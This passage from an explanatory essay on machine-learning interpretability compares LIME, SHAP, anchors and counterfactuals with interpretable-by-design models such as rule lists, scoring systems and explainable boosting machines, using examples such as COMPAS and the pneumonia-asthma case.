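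$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2.$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Using 5,000 altered versions, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes.

The size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Suppose we explain the function $x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$ by fitting a line directly to $x$, without dividing $x$ into bins. If the weighted samples are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation $s$, the best line has a slope of $3s^2 - 3$, which is −2.25 for $s = 0.5$ and +9 for $s = 2$. The small neighbourhood mostly covers the falling part of the curve, while the large one includes the steep rises on either side. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found a similar change of sign when they varied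 the neighbourhood size for a model trained on wine data.

Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the standard software for tables of numbers, which adds another choice. It sorts each feature into bins, four by default, and the "part" that can be present or absent is membership of the bin that contains the input's value. For a linear model with weight $\lambda_j$ on a feature, they prove that the score approaches

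$$\lambda_j \times \big(\text{mean of the input's bin} - \text{average of the other bins' means}\big)$$

as the number of samples grows. Suppose that the weight is 1, the feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The other means are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the score is about 3.3. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other means also average 0. The score is 0, although the model uses the feature exactly as before. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features, and going from four bins to five reduced all ten scores to nearly zero.

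The user must also choose how to remove part of an input. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to paint over the missing patches. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, used a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They covered all patches but one. Filling each covered patch with its own average colour left the probability at 77%, probably because the outlines remained visible. Painting the patches black reduced it to 9%. The covered patches therefore seem almost irrelevant or crucial depending on the filling.

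LIME doesn't generally satisfy completeness. In the product model at (1, 1), suppose we switch off a feature by setting it to 0 and sample all four combinations equally often. If all four have the same weight, each feature scores 0.5. If each missing feature halves a sample's weight, each feature scores 0.67, and the total is 1.33 even though the prediction is only 1 above the baseline. With either weighting, the scores at (−1, −1) are the same as at (1, 1). Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's explanations are linear in the model, apart from sampling noise, if LIME uses all the features. Selecting features with the lasso breaks this linearity because the selection depends on the model.

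Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Patches of an image can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the relevant property isn't in any one patch. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered versions and reporting the result to the user.

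### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. One starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes when feature $j$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

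$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Shapley proved that his method is the only one that always satisfies completeness and linearity, gives equal scores to interchangeable features, and gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$. The best-known application to machine learning is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee proved a related uniqueness result that relies on *consistency*, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set. Both results take $v$ as given, so neither determines what it means for a feature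 to be absent.

For the product model, the usual approach is to average over the absent features. Since each feature averages zero, the values at (1, 1) are

- $v(\emptyset) = \mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = 0$,
- $v(\{1\}) = 1 \times \mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$,
- $v(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[X_1] \times 1 = 0$,
- $v(\{1,2\}) = 1 \times 1 = 1$.

If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0. If it comes after $x_2$, it adds 1. Its Shapley value is

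$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5,$$

and by symmetry $\phi_2 = 0.5$. At (−1, −1), a feature on its own again gives 0 and the two together give $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$, so the scores are once more 0.5 and 0.5.

The two inputs have the same prediction and the same explanation, but raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increases the output from 1 to 1.1 at (1, 1) and decreases it from 1 to 0.9 at (−1, −1). Someone who took a score of 0.5 to mean that a higher $x_1$ leads to a higher output would be wrong at (−1, −1). The scores correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average, but they don't show what happens when a feature changes. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have nonetheless claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score.

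**What it means to remove a feature.** The two main versions of $v$ are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The *interventional* version keeps the present features fixed and fills in the others from a baseline distribution, regardless of whether the combination makes sense. The *conditional* version fills them in only with values that are plausible given the present features. These are the variants that Chen and colleagues compared in their experiment with body mass index.

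The interventional and conditional versions can give very different scores. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The interventional scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.9, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.9$ and the scores are 0.55 and 0.45. Both pairs add up to 1, but the conditional version gives nearly half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

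This argument seems to favor the interventional version. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend that version for almost all uses because they think the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one, like permutation importance, runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. The conditional version avoids this but requires estimating how all the features depend on each other, which is difficult when there are many. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee initially defined SHAP by conditional expectations. However, KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method they introduced in the same paper, is interventional by default. "The SHAP value" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst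 says which version they used.

**Computing the values.** An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset of features. For the loan model, that means as many subsets per prediction as there are possible applicants. KernelSHAP instead samples subsets and fits a linear model to them, like LIME. It gives a subset with $s$ features the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)},$$

which is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit has to be exact for those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if one includes all subsets. In the product example, this weighting gives 0.5 for each feature, and the fitted line now matches the prediction exactly. For collections of trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values in a reasonable time, in an interventional version or an approximately conditional one.

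Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values follow paths from the baseline to the input, but each path changes one feature at a time, and the result is the average over all orders. The two methods agree on the product model with a baseline of (0, 0) but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller feature along the whole line. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither feature alone can raise the minimum from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

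| Method | Main choices | Completeness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Signed or absolute values | No | Yes, if signed |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level, number of samples | No | Yes, if signed |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline, number of steps | Yes, with enough steps | Yes |
| LIME | Parts, neighbourhood size, how to switch parts off | Not in general | Only without feature selection |
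| Shapley values | Baseline distribution, interventional or conditional removal | Yes | Yes |

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is usually enough to determine the model's decision. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors in 2018 as an alternative to LIME's linear scores. For a loan applicant, an anchor might be "income above €40,000 and no missed payments", if nearly all applicants who meet both conditions get the same decision.

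Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, who also prove that all the explanations in their study can be uninformative if nothing limits the model's complexity, define two measures of a rule $R$. *Coverage* is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. *Precision* is the probability that an input that satisfies it gets the same class as the input $x$ being explained:

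$$\text{coverage}(R) = P(R), \qquad \text{precision}(R) = P\big(c(X) = c(x) \mid R\big),$$

where $c$ is the model's classification. A user typically sets a minimum precision and then looks for a rule with high coverage.

Suppose that we classify inputs by whether the product $x_1x_2$ is positive, and that both features are spread evenly and independently between −2 and 2. Possible rules for the input (1, 1) include:

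| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > -0.5$ | 80% | 31% |
| $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ | 100% | 25% |

If the minimum precision is 75%, two rules qualify, and the one with $x_2 > -0.5$ has the higher coverage. If the minimum is 95%, only the last rule qualifies. The choice of rule also depends on the distribution of inputs. If $x_2$ were positive in 95% of the cases in which $x_1$ is, $x_1 > 0$ would be sufficient on its own, even though the model would be the same.

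For the input (−1, −1), the perfectly precise rule is that both features are negative. Anchors therefore distinguish the two points that have identical Shapley values. They can also express an interaction directly, because a rule can require several conditions at once. But an anchor gives no information about inputs that don't satisfy it, so a rejected applicant can learn from a perfectly precise anchor which facts were enough for the rejection, but not which change would have led to an approval.

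### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives an input for which the decision would have been different. The standard version, from Wachter and colleagues in 2017, uses the nearest such input. Günther and colleagues write it as $x + v^*$, where

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v} \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x + v) \neq c(x).$$

For the classifier based on the product model, a nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) lowers either feature to just below 0 and leaves the other unchanged. For (−1, −1), it raises either feature to just above 0. These counterfactuals give the direction of change, which the Shapley values leave out. But each point has two equally good counterfactuals, and an institution that reports only one makes a choice for the recipient.

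The answer also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of euros to twice their years in their current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and three years in the job has a total of 46. If we measure straight-line distance with income in thousands of euros, the nearest approved input has €800 more income and 1.6 more years in the job. If we measure income in single euros, the same €800 adds a distance of 800 instead of 0.8, so the nearest approved input has two more years in the job and practically the same income. Software often rescales the features to avoid this dependence on units, but the choice of scale is still a judgement about which changes count as small.

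The definition of a counterfactual also doesn't require the change to be possible. The nearest counterfactual may make the applicant younger, so users who want practical advice have to specify which features can change and in which direction.

For complex models, finding the nearest counterfactual is often too hard, so software uses a heuristic search. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish *strong* counterfactuals, which are the nearest, from *weak* ones, which are any inputs with a different outcome. A strong counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision. If a weak one shows an applicant that €5,000 more income would have been enough, €500 might have been enough too.

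## The case for explaining models after training

All the methods described so far explain a finished model without changing it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) see this as the main advantage of these methods. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, they argue for keeping the explanation separate from the model, because insisting on a readable model reduces flexibility, accuracy and usability.

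### What the separation allows

Suppose a company wants to classify sentences as positive or negative. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, no short list of rules could cover the vocabulary, let alone negation, so a readable model would be inaccurate. If a separate procedure explains the model, the company can use the most accurate one it can train. Rudin denies that readable models have to predict worse, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that people should prefer a readable model when it is equally accurate.

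The same method also works on very different models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network, handled the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were bar charts of word weights, even though the network represents text as lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A company can therefore replace its model and keep the explanation format its staff are used to, or compare two candidate models in the same terms. But someone who took the network's chart literally would think that the network treats "bad" on its own as positive. Both "not" and "bad" got positive weights because only the combination makes the sentence positive.

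Post hoc methods don't require retraining a model, so people can use them to examine models that are already in use. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions of Inception, an image classifier trained by Google. Inception had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

Finally, different people can get different explanations of the same model. A lender could give a rejected applicant a counterfactual and its own engineers a table of permutation scores. People also differ in how much detail they can use. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. An interpretable model usually fixes the format and the level of detail in advance.

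They concede that this flexibility has drawbacks. If a model is very complex, a global explanation may be impossible, and local explanations may seem to contradict each other because the model uses a feature differently in different cases. A black-box model may be unacceptable where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation.

### The husky-and-wolf experiment

The LIME paper also tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

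The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue.

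| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The experiment also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Because every student judged a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether explanations make people better at telling good models from bad ones or just more suspicious of all models.

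The snow was also easy to recognise as a flaw, since everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks heat maps are very useful for spotting glaring shortcuts like this, but not for understanding a medical model as a whole. If a map highlights an unfamiliar part of a scan, a doctor may be unable to tell whether the model has picked up an artefact or found a pattern that people have missed.

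Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments examined a classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. The classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57% accurate.

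Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers, who didn't need to know any machine learning, to mark words in the explanations that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, with each worker spending under four minutes per round, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This is good evidence that people can use explanations to repair a model, though the researchers didn't compare these workers with others who chose words without explanations.

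### Justifying trust in a decision

Showing that a decision deserves trust is different from finding a fault, and Ribeiro and colleagues hope explanations can do both. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They think this list lets the doctor make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction.

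The ambitious claim for post hoc explanations is that they can justify trust in a decision, while the modest claim is that an explanation is a statistic of the model that answers one stated question. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) similarly distinguish explanations that serve human values ("BLUE") from those that help people question and debug models ("RED"). They think researchers have neglected RED explanations.

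The flu example shows why the ambitious claim is hard to establish. An explanation can list sensible symptoms even when the model is wrong about the patient. It might also describe the model inaccurately, which is the main objection of Rudin and other critics.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that explanations can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and we rely on those experts anyway. Hatherley and colleagues also think doctors can justify a decision by combining post hoc explanations with other information, such as how the developers designed and tested the system.

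But we trust a doctor largely because of training and a good record, and the equivalent for a model is testing it on real patients. The comparison with experts is therefore a better argument for using well-tested black-box models than for believing their explanations. Hatherley and colleagues themselves give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about their own job. A lack of money would be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, a loan applicant who acts on an unfaithful explanation of a model's decision could still be rejected.

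To support the ambitious claim, researchers would need to show

- that the model is accurate for cases like the one at hand,
- that the explanation is faithful in that case,
- that people who see explanations follow correct predictions more often and wrong ones less often than people who see only the predictions.

Higher trust alone isn't enough to justify post hoc explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations with no content produced about as much reported trust as real ones. They also cite a study in which heat maps helped experts decide when to overrule a model.

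### Oh's defence and the 2026 reply

Scientists often want to learn about the world from explanations of a model. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that they can do this even when an explanation doesn't capture every detail of the model. Scientists already learn from simplified models that are strictly false, and Oh thinks an explanation can be useful in the same way if its users state its limits and test what it suggests. Oh calls this *bounded factivity*, meaning truth within acknowledged limits. Oh also describes *mediated understanding*, in which knowledge comes from a cycle where scientists draw a hypothesis from an explanation, test it, and use the results to help choose and interpret further explanations.

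The defence covers only supervised models (those trained on examples with known answers) that scientists can access and use for research. Oh excludes proprietary systems and generative models, so the argument doesn't extend to COMPAS or chatbots. The first version also excluded explanation methods that do no better than random scores. Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so it is unclear how inaccurate an explanation can be and still be useful.

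Oh's only case study is a project on type 2 diabetes, since published as *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained neural networks on images of pancreas tissue from 100 living donors, 35 of whom had the disease. Heat maps showed that the networks focused on fat cells, connective tissue and islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured these structures directly and tested them in separate statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. Donors with diabetes had more connective tissue, and their islets were closer to fat cells.

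The explanations clearly helped the researchers decide what to measure, but the strength of the resulting findings is less clear. The main regression's 600 observations are six slides from each of the 100 donors, and it has no term for the donor, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results. In a second set of images, which gave one set of measurements per donor, none of the tissue features was significantly associated with diabetes, though Klein and colleagues note that this analysis was less sensitive.

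Oh also took the networks' success with markers for other cells as a challenge to the usual focus on insulin-producing beta cells. The published paper is more cautious because one of those markers also faintly stains beta cells, so the network may have used beta cells indirectly.

Oh has since co-written a paper that limits what such a defence can establish. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a model's good predictions and an explanation's faithfulness to that model don't together justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. Testing the predictions compares outputs with outcomes, and testing faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

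They give three cases, each harder to detect than the last:

1. **The model uses a cue that fails elsewhere.** Researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, and heat maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
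2. **The model uses a cue that works everywhere anyone can test.** If sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones, a model that detects the position makes the same predictions as one that detects the disease. More data of the same kind can't separate the two. A scientist would have to edit an image, or find a ward that positions all patients in the same way.
3. **The model is always right but works differently.** As a simple illustration, suppose a natural process adds up $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ one step at a time, and a model computes $n(n+1)/2$. The model is correct for every $n$, and it would be perfectly faithful to say that it multiplies two numbers and halves the result. But the natural process doesn't multiply anything.

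Oh and Jin also consider building known causes into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to mention them. They object that the knowledge then comes from the scientist's assumption, not from the explanation. This objection would apply to interpretable models too.

One step in their argument seems too strict. They say that if a false belief could have the same support as a true one, that support can't justify the true one. Almost all evidence is compatible with error, and a positive medical test can justify a diagnosis even if some healthy people also test positive. But doctors can measure a test's error rate, and there is no comparable figure for how often accurate models work the same way as what they predict.

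A weaker version of Oh's defence still holds, in which explanations supply hypotheses and other evidence has to support them. The diabetes study fits this description. To claim that fat cells near the islets contribute to diabetes, researchers would need independent evidence, such as an experiment that changes the fat cells and measures the effect on insulin.

### Explanations as statistics of a model

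Bordt and colleagues make a modest case for post hoc explanations. They think much of the research has been confused by goals that its fairly simple methods could never meet. "Trust" and "understanding" are too broad for any single statistic to capture, so researchers should say which specific question a method answers.

On one definition, a statistic has an *interpretation* if it makes an intuitive idea precise and is clearly linked to that idea. Counterfactuals meet this definition because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Anchors meet it too. It is also clear what both leave out. For example, a counterfactual for one applicant may not work for another.

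Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions fail the test. All the methods are supposed to show which features are "important", but they give very different scores, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. In mathematics, by contrast, several definitions of a computable function turned out to be equivalent, which is a strong reason to think they capture the intuitive idea.

Another way to defend a definition is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one definition has them all. Shapley's theorem seems to do this, but it doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be absent. Still, disagreement between methods shows only that "importance" is ambiguous. For example, the two attribution variants that Chen and colleagues compared are each useful for a different question.

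Bordt and colleagues recommend directly using a statistic for the property someone cares about, if one exists. A score of zero for ethnicity doesn't show that a loan model is fair, because the model could treat ethnic groups differently through postcode. A fairness measure can compare the groups' approval rates. They also expect most explanations, other than counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to people with training in data science. This casts doubt on the hope that every audience can have an explanation that suits it. Even trained scientists often misread a *p*-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and SHAP values are at least as complicated.

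The modest claim needs much less evidence than the ambitious one. Someone who reports a counterfactual has to run the model on the changed input and check that the decision flips. To call it the nearest counterfactual, they also have to rule out closer ones. Someone who reports a surrogate has to say how well it matches the model on inputs that weren't used to build it. None of these checks requires the model's predictions to be correct. If the explanation is for doctors or loan applicants, someone also has to check that such readers understand which question it answers.

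## The case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues that interpretable models should replace black boxes that are explained after the fact, partly because any explanation is limited in what it can achieve and partly because of what has gone wrong in practice.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong," meaning that an explanation separate from a black-box model must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, and if that explanation were also simple enough to read, the black box would have been unnecessary.

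Suppose the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases. It is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who receives an explanation doesn't know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

An explanation model can agree almost perfectly with the original and still misrepresent how it works, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk whose formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so ProPublica's model may have used race to make up for a poor fit.

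A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a risk score depends only on age, and gives 6 points at age 20 and 0 points at ages 40 and 60. Everyone in group A is 40, while half of group B are 20 and half are 60. The linear formula

$$6 - 0.15 \times \text{age} + 3 \times (\text{1 if in group B, otherwise 0})$$

gives the correct score for every person. It also adds three points for belonging to group B, which the real score ignores.

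COMPAS could still treat racial groups unequally through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. But ProPublica's model couldn't show which features COMPAS uses. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Some explanations are also too incomplete to be useful. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter to an image classifier but doesn't show what the classifier does with them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". People who demonstrate a method usually show only the map for the correct class, which makes the map seem more informative than it is.

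Rudin's other objections are practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and many may not know this. If clerks enter each of its 130 or so factors wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### What a partial explanation is worth

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. Sokol and Vogt point out that counterfactuals, and individual curves that show how one prediction responds to one feature, are partial but accurate about the model. For example, "You would have got the loan with €5,000 more income" can be exactly true without describing anything else the model does.

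A surrogate does aim to reproduce the model, but its error can be measured and reported. Someone with access to both can also run them on a given case and compare the outputs, so they can sometimes tell whether that case is among the 10% that are wrong. The surrogate may match the model's output for the wrong reasons, but changing an input can reveal this. According to the formula in the toy example, moving a 40-year-old from group A to group B should add three points, but the real score doesn't change.

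The error should be reported for separate groups as well as overall. If 20% of loan applicants have a guarantor, a surrogate could agree with the model on 90% of all applicants and still disagree with it on half of those with guarantors.

The weakest step in Rudin's argument is the one from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, because one can test a model's accuracy without any explanation. The rest of the argument is about who has to do the checking. A rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model, and an engineer looking for a fault has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

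### Rule lists, sparse trees and scoring systems

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist for many problems because the Rashomon set is often large enough to contain a simple one. Finding it can be hard. One example that researchers did find is a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years, which Rudin reports is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida:

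1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list by minimising a combination of error and size:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

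Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of allowed rule lists, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The same objective works for sparse decision trees, with the number of leaves as the size.

Older algorithms add one condition at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems that rule out many lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

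A scoring system is a linear model with a few whole-number weights, which a person can add up by hand. Doctors have written hundreds of them. An algorithm called RiskSLIM learns one from data by solving

$$\min_{b_1, \dots, b_d \in \{-10, \dots, 10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0],$$

where $y_i$ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, and $b_j$ is the number of points for feature $j$. The first part is the usual loss for logistic regression, and the second charges $\lambda$ for each feature used. One could instead fit an ordinary logistic regression and round the weights, but according to Rudin this tends to be inaccurate. A RiskSLIM model for arrest within three years of release has five terms, each worth 1 or −1 point.

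### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Additive models allow a curve for each feature instead of a fixed number of points. With pairwise interactions, they have the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a baseline score and $g$ converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms add up. A person can view each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map. The product model from earlier sections needs a single pair term.

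The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as open-source software. Training goes roughly as follows, with some of the detail from *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021):

1. The algorithm sorts the values of each feature into bins.
2. It fits a small decision tree that can use only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to the model.
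3. It fits a tree on the second feature to the errors that remain, then one on the third, and so on. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it repeats this cycle many times.
4. It adds up all the trees for each feature, which turns them into a single lookup table.
5. It searches the remaining errors for useful pairs of features and adds the best of them as two-feature tables.

Because each small step uses one feature, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model divides the effect more evenly among correlated features. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number in each table and adds the numbers together.

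We can work through such a prediction with numbers from a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained it with an earlier version of this method to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. Suppose two patients each have a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about one point, and all their other terms except age are zero.

| | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
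|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Fever | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total score | −0.847 | −1.467 |
| Probability of death | 30% | 19% |

The total $s$ is a log-odds score, which the formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts to a probability. Without the fever, the probabilities would be 14% for the older patient and 8% for the younger. The fever's one point therefore adds about 16 percentage points for the older patient and 11 for the younger, although it multiplies the odds by 2.7 for both. Someone who reads the terms as changes in probability would misjudge the fever's effect, even though the terms are the model's actual computation.

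### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate were neural networks. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

The doctors thought this pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatics home, it would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

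The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for real patients.

About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 features and 56 terms, including ten interactions. The asthma pattern was easy to see in its graphs. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got care sooner. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) also mentions heart disease and says the rule-based model had missed the patterns for both heart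 disease and chest pain.

Another graph revealed a quirk in the heart rate data. The curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently coded normal rates as 0.

An expert can repair an additive model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve, without changing the other terms. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such edits and uses it to set the predicted risk for asthmatics to the average. The paper calls this change conservative because their true risk may be higher than average. It also uses the tool to smooth a sudden rise in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87.

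Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would get better predictions by keeping it. He advises against removing features like asthma from the data, because correlated features such as chronic lung disease could then absorb some of the pattern and make it harder to spot.

The case is good evidence that people should inspect a medical model before they use it, but weaker evidence against post hoc explanation. If the neural network had learned the pattern, an analyst could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" for every patient and seen the predicted risk fall. The additive model does have an advantage, because its 56 terms are the whole model, while average curves for a neural network can hide interactions. But doctors still have to recognise a flaw when they see it, and few are as obvious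 as a prediction that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

### Too many terms and irregular curves

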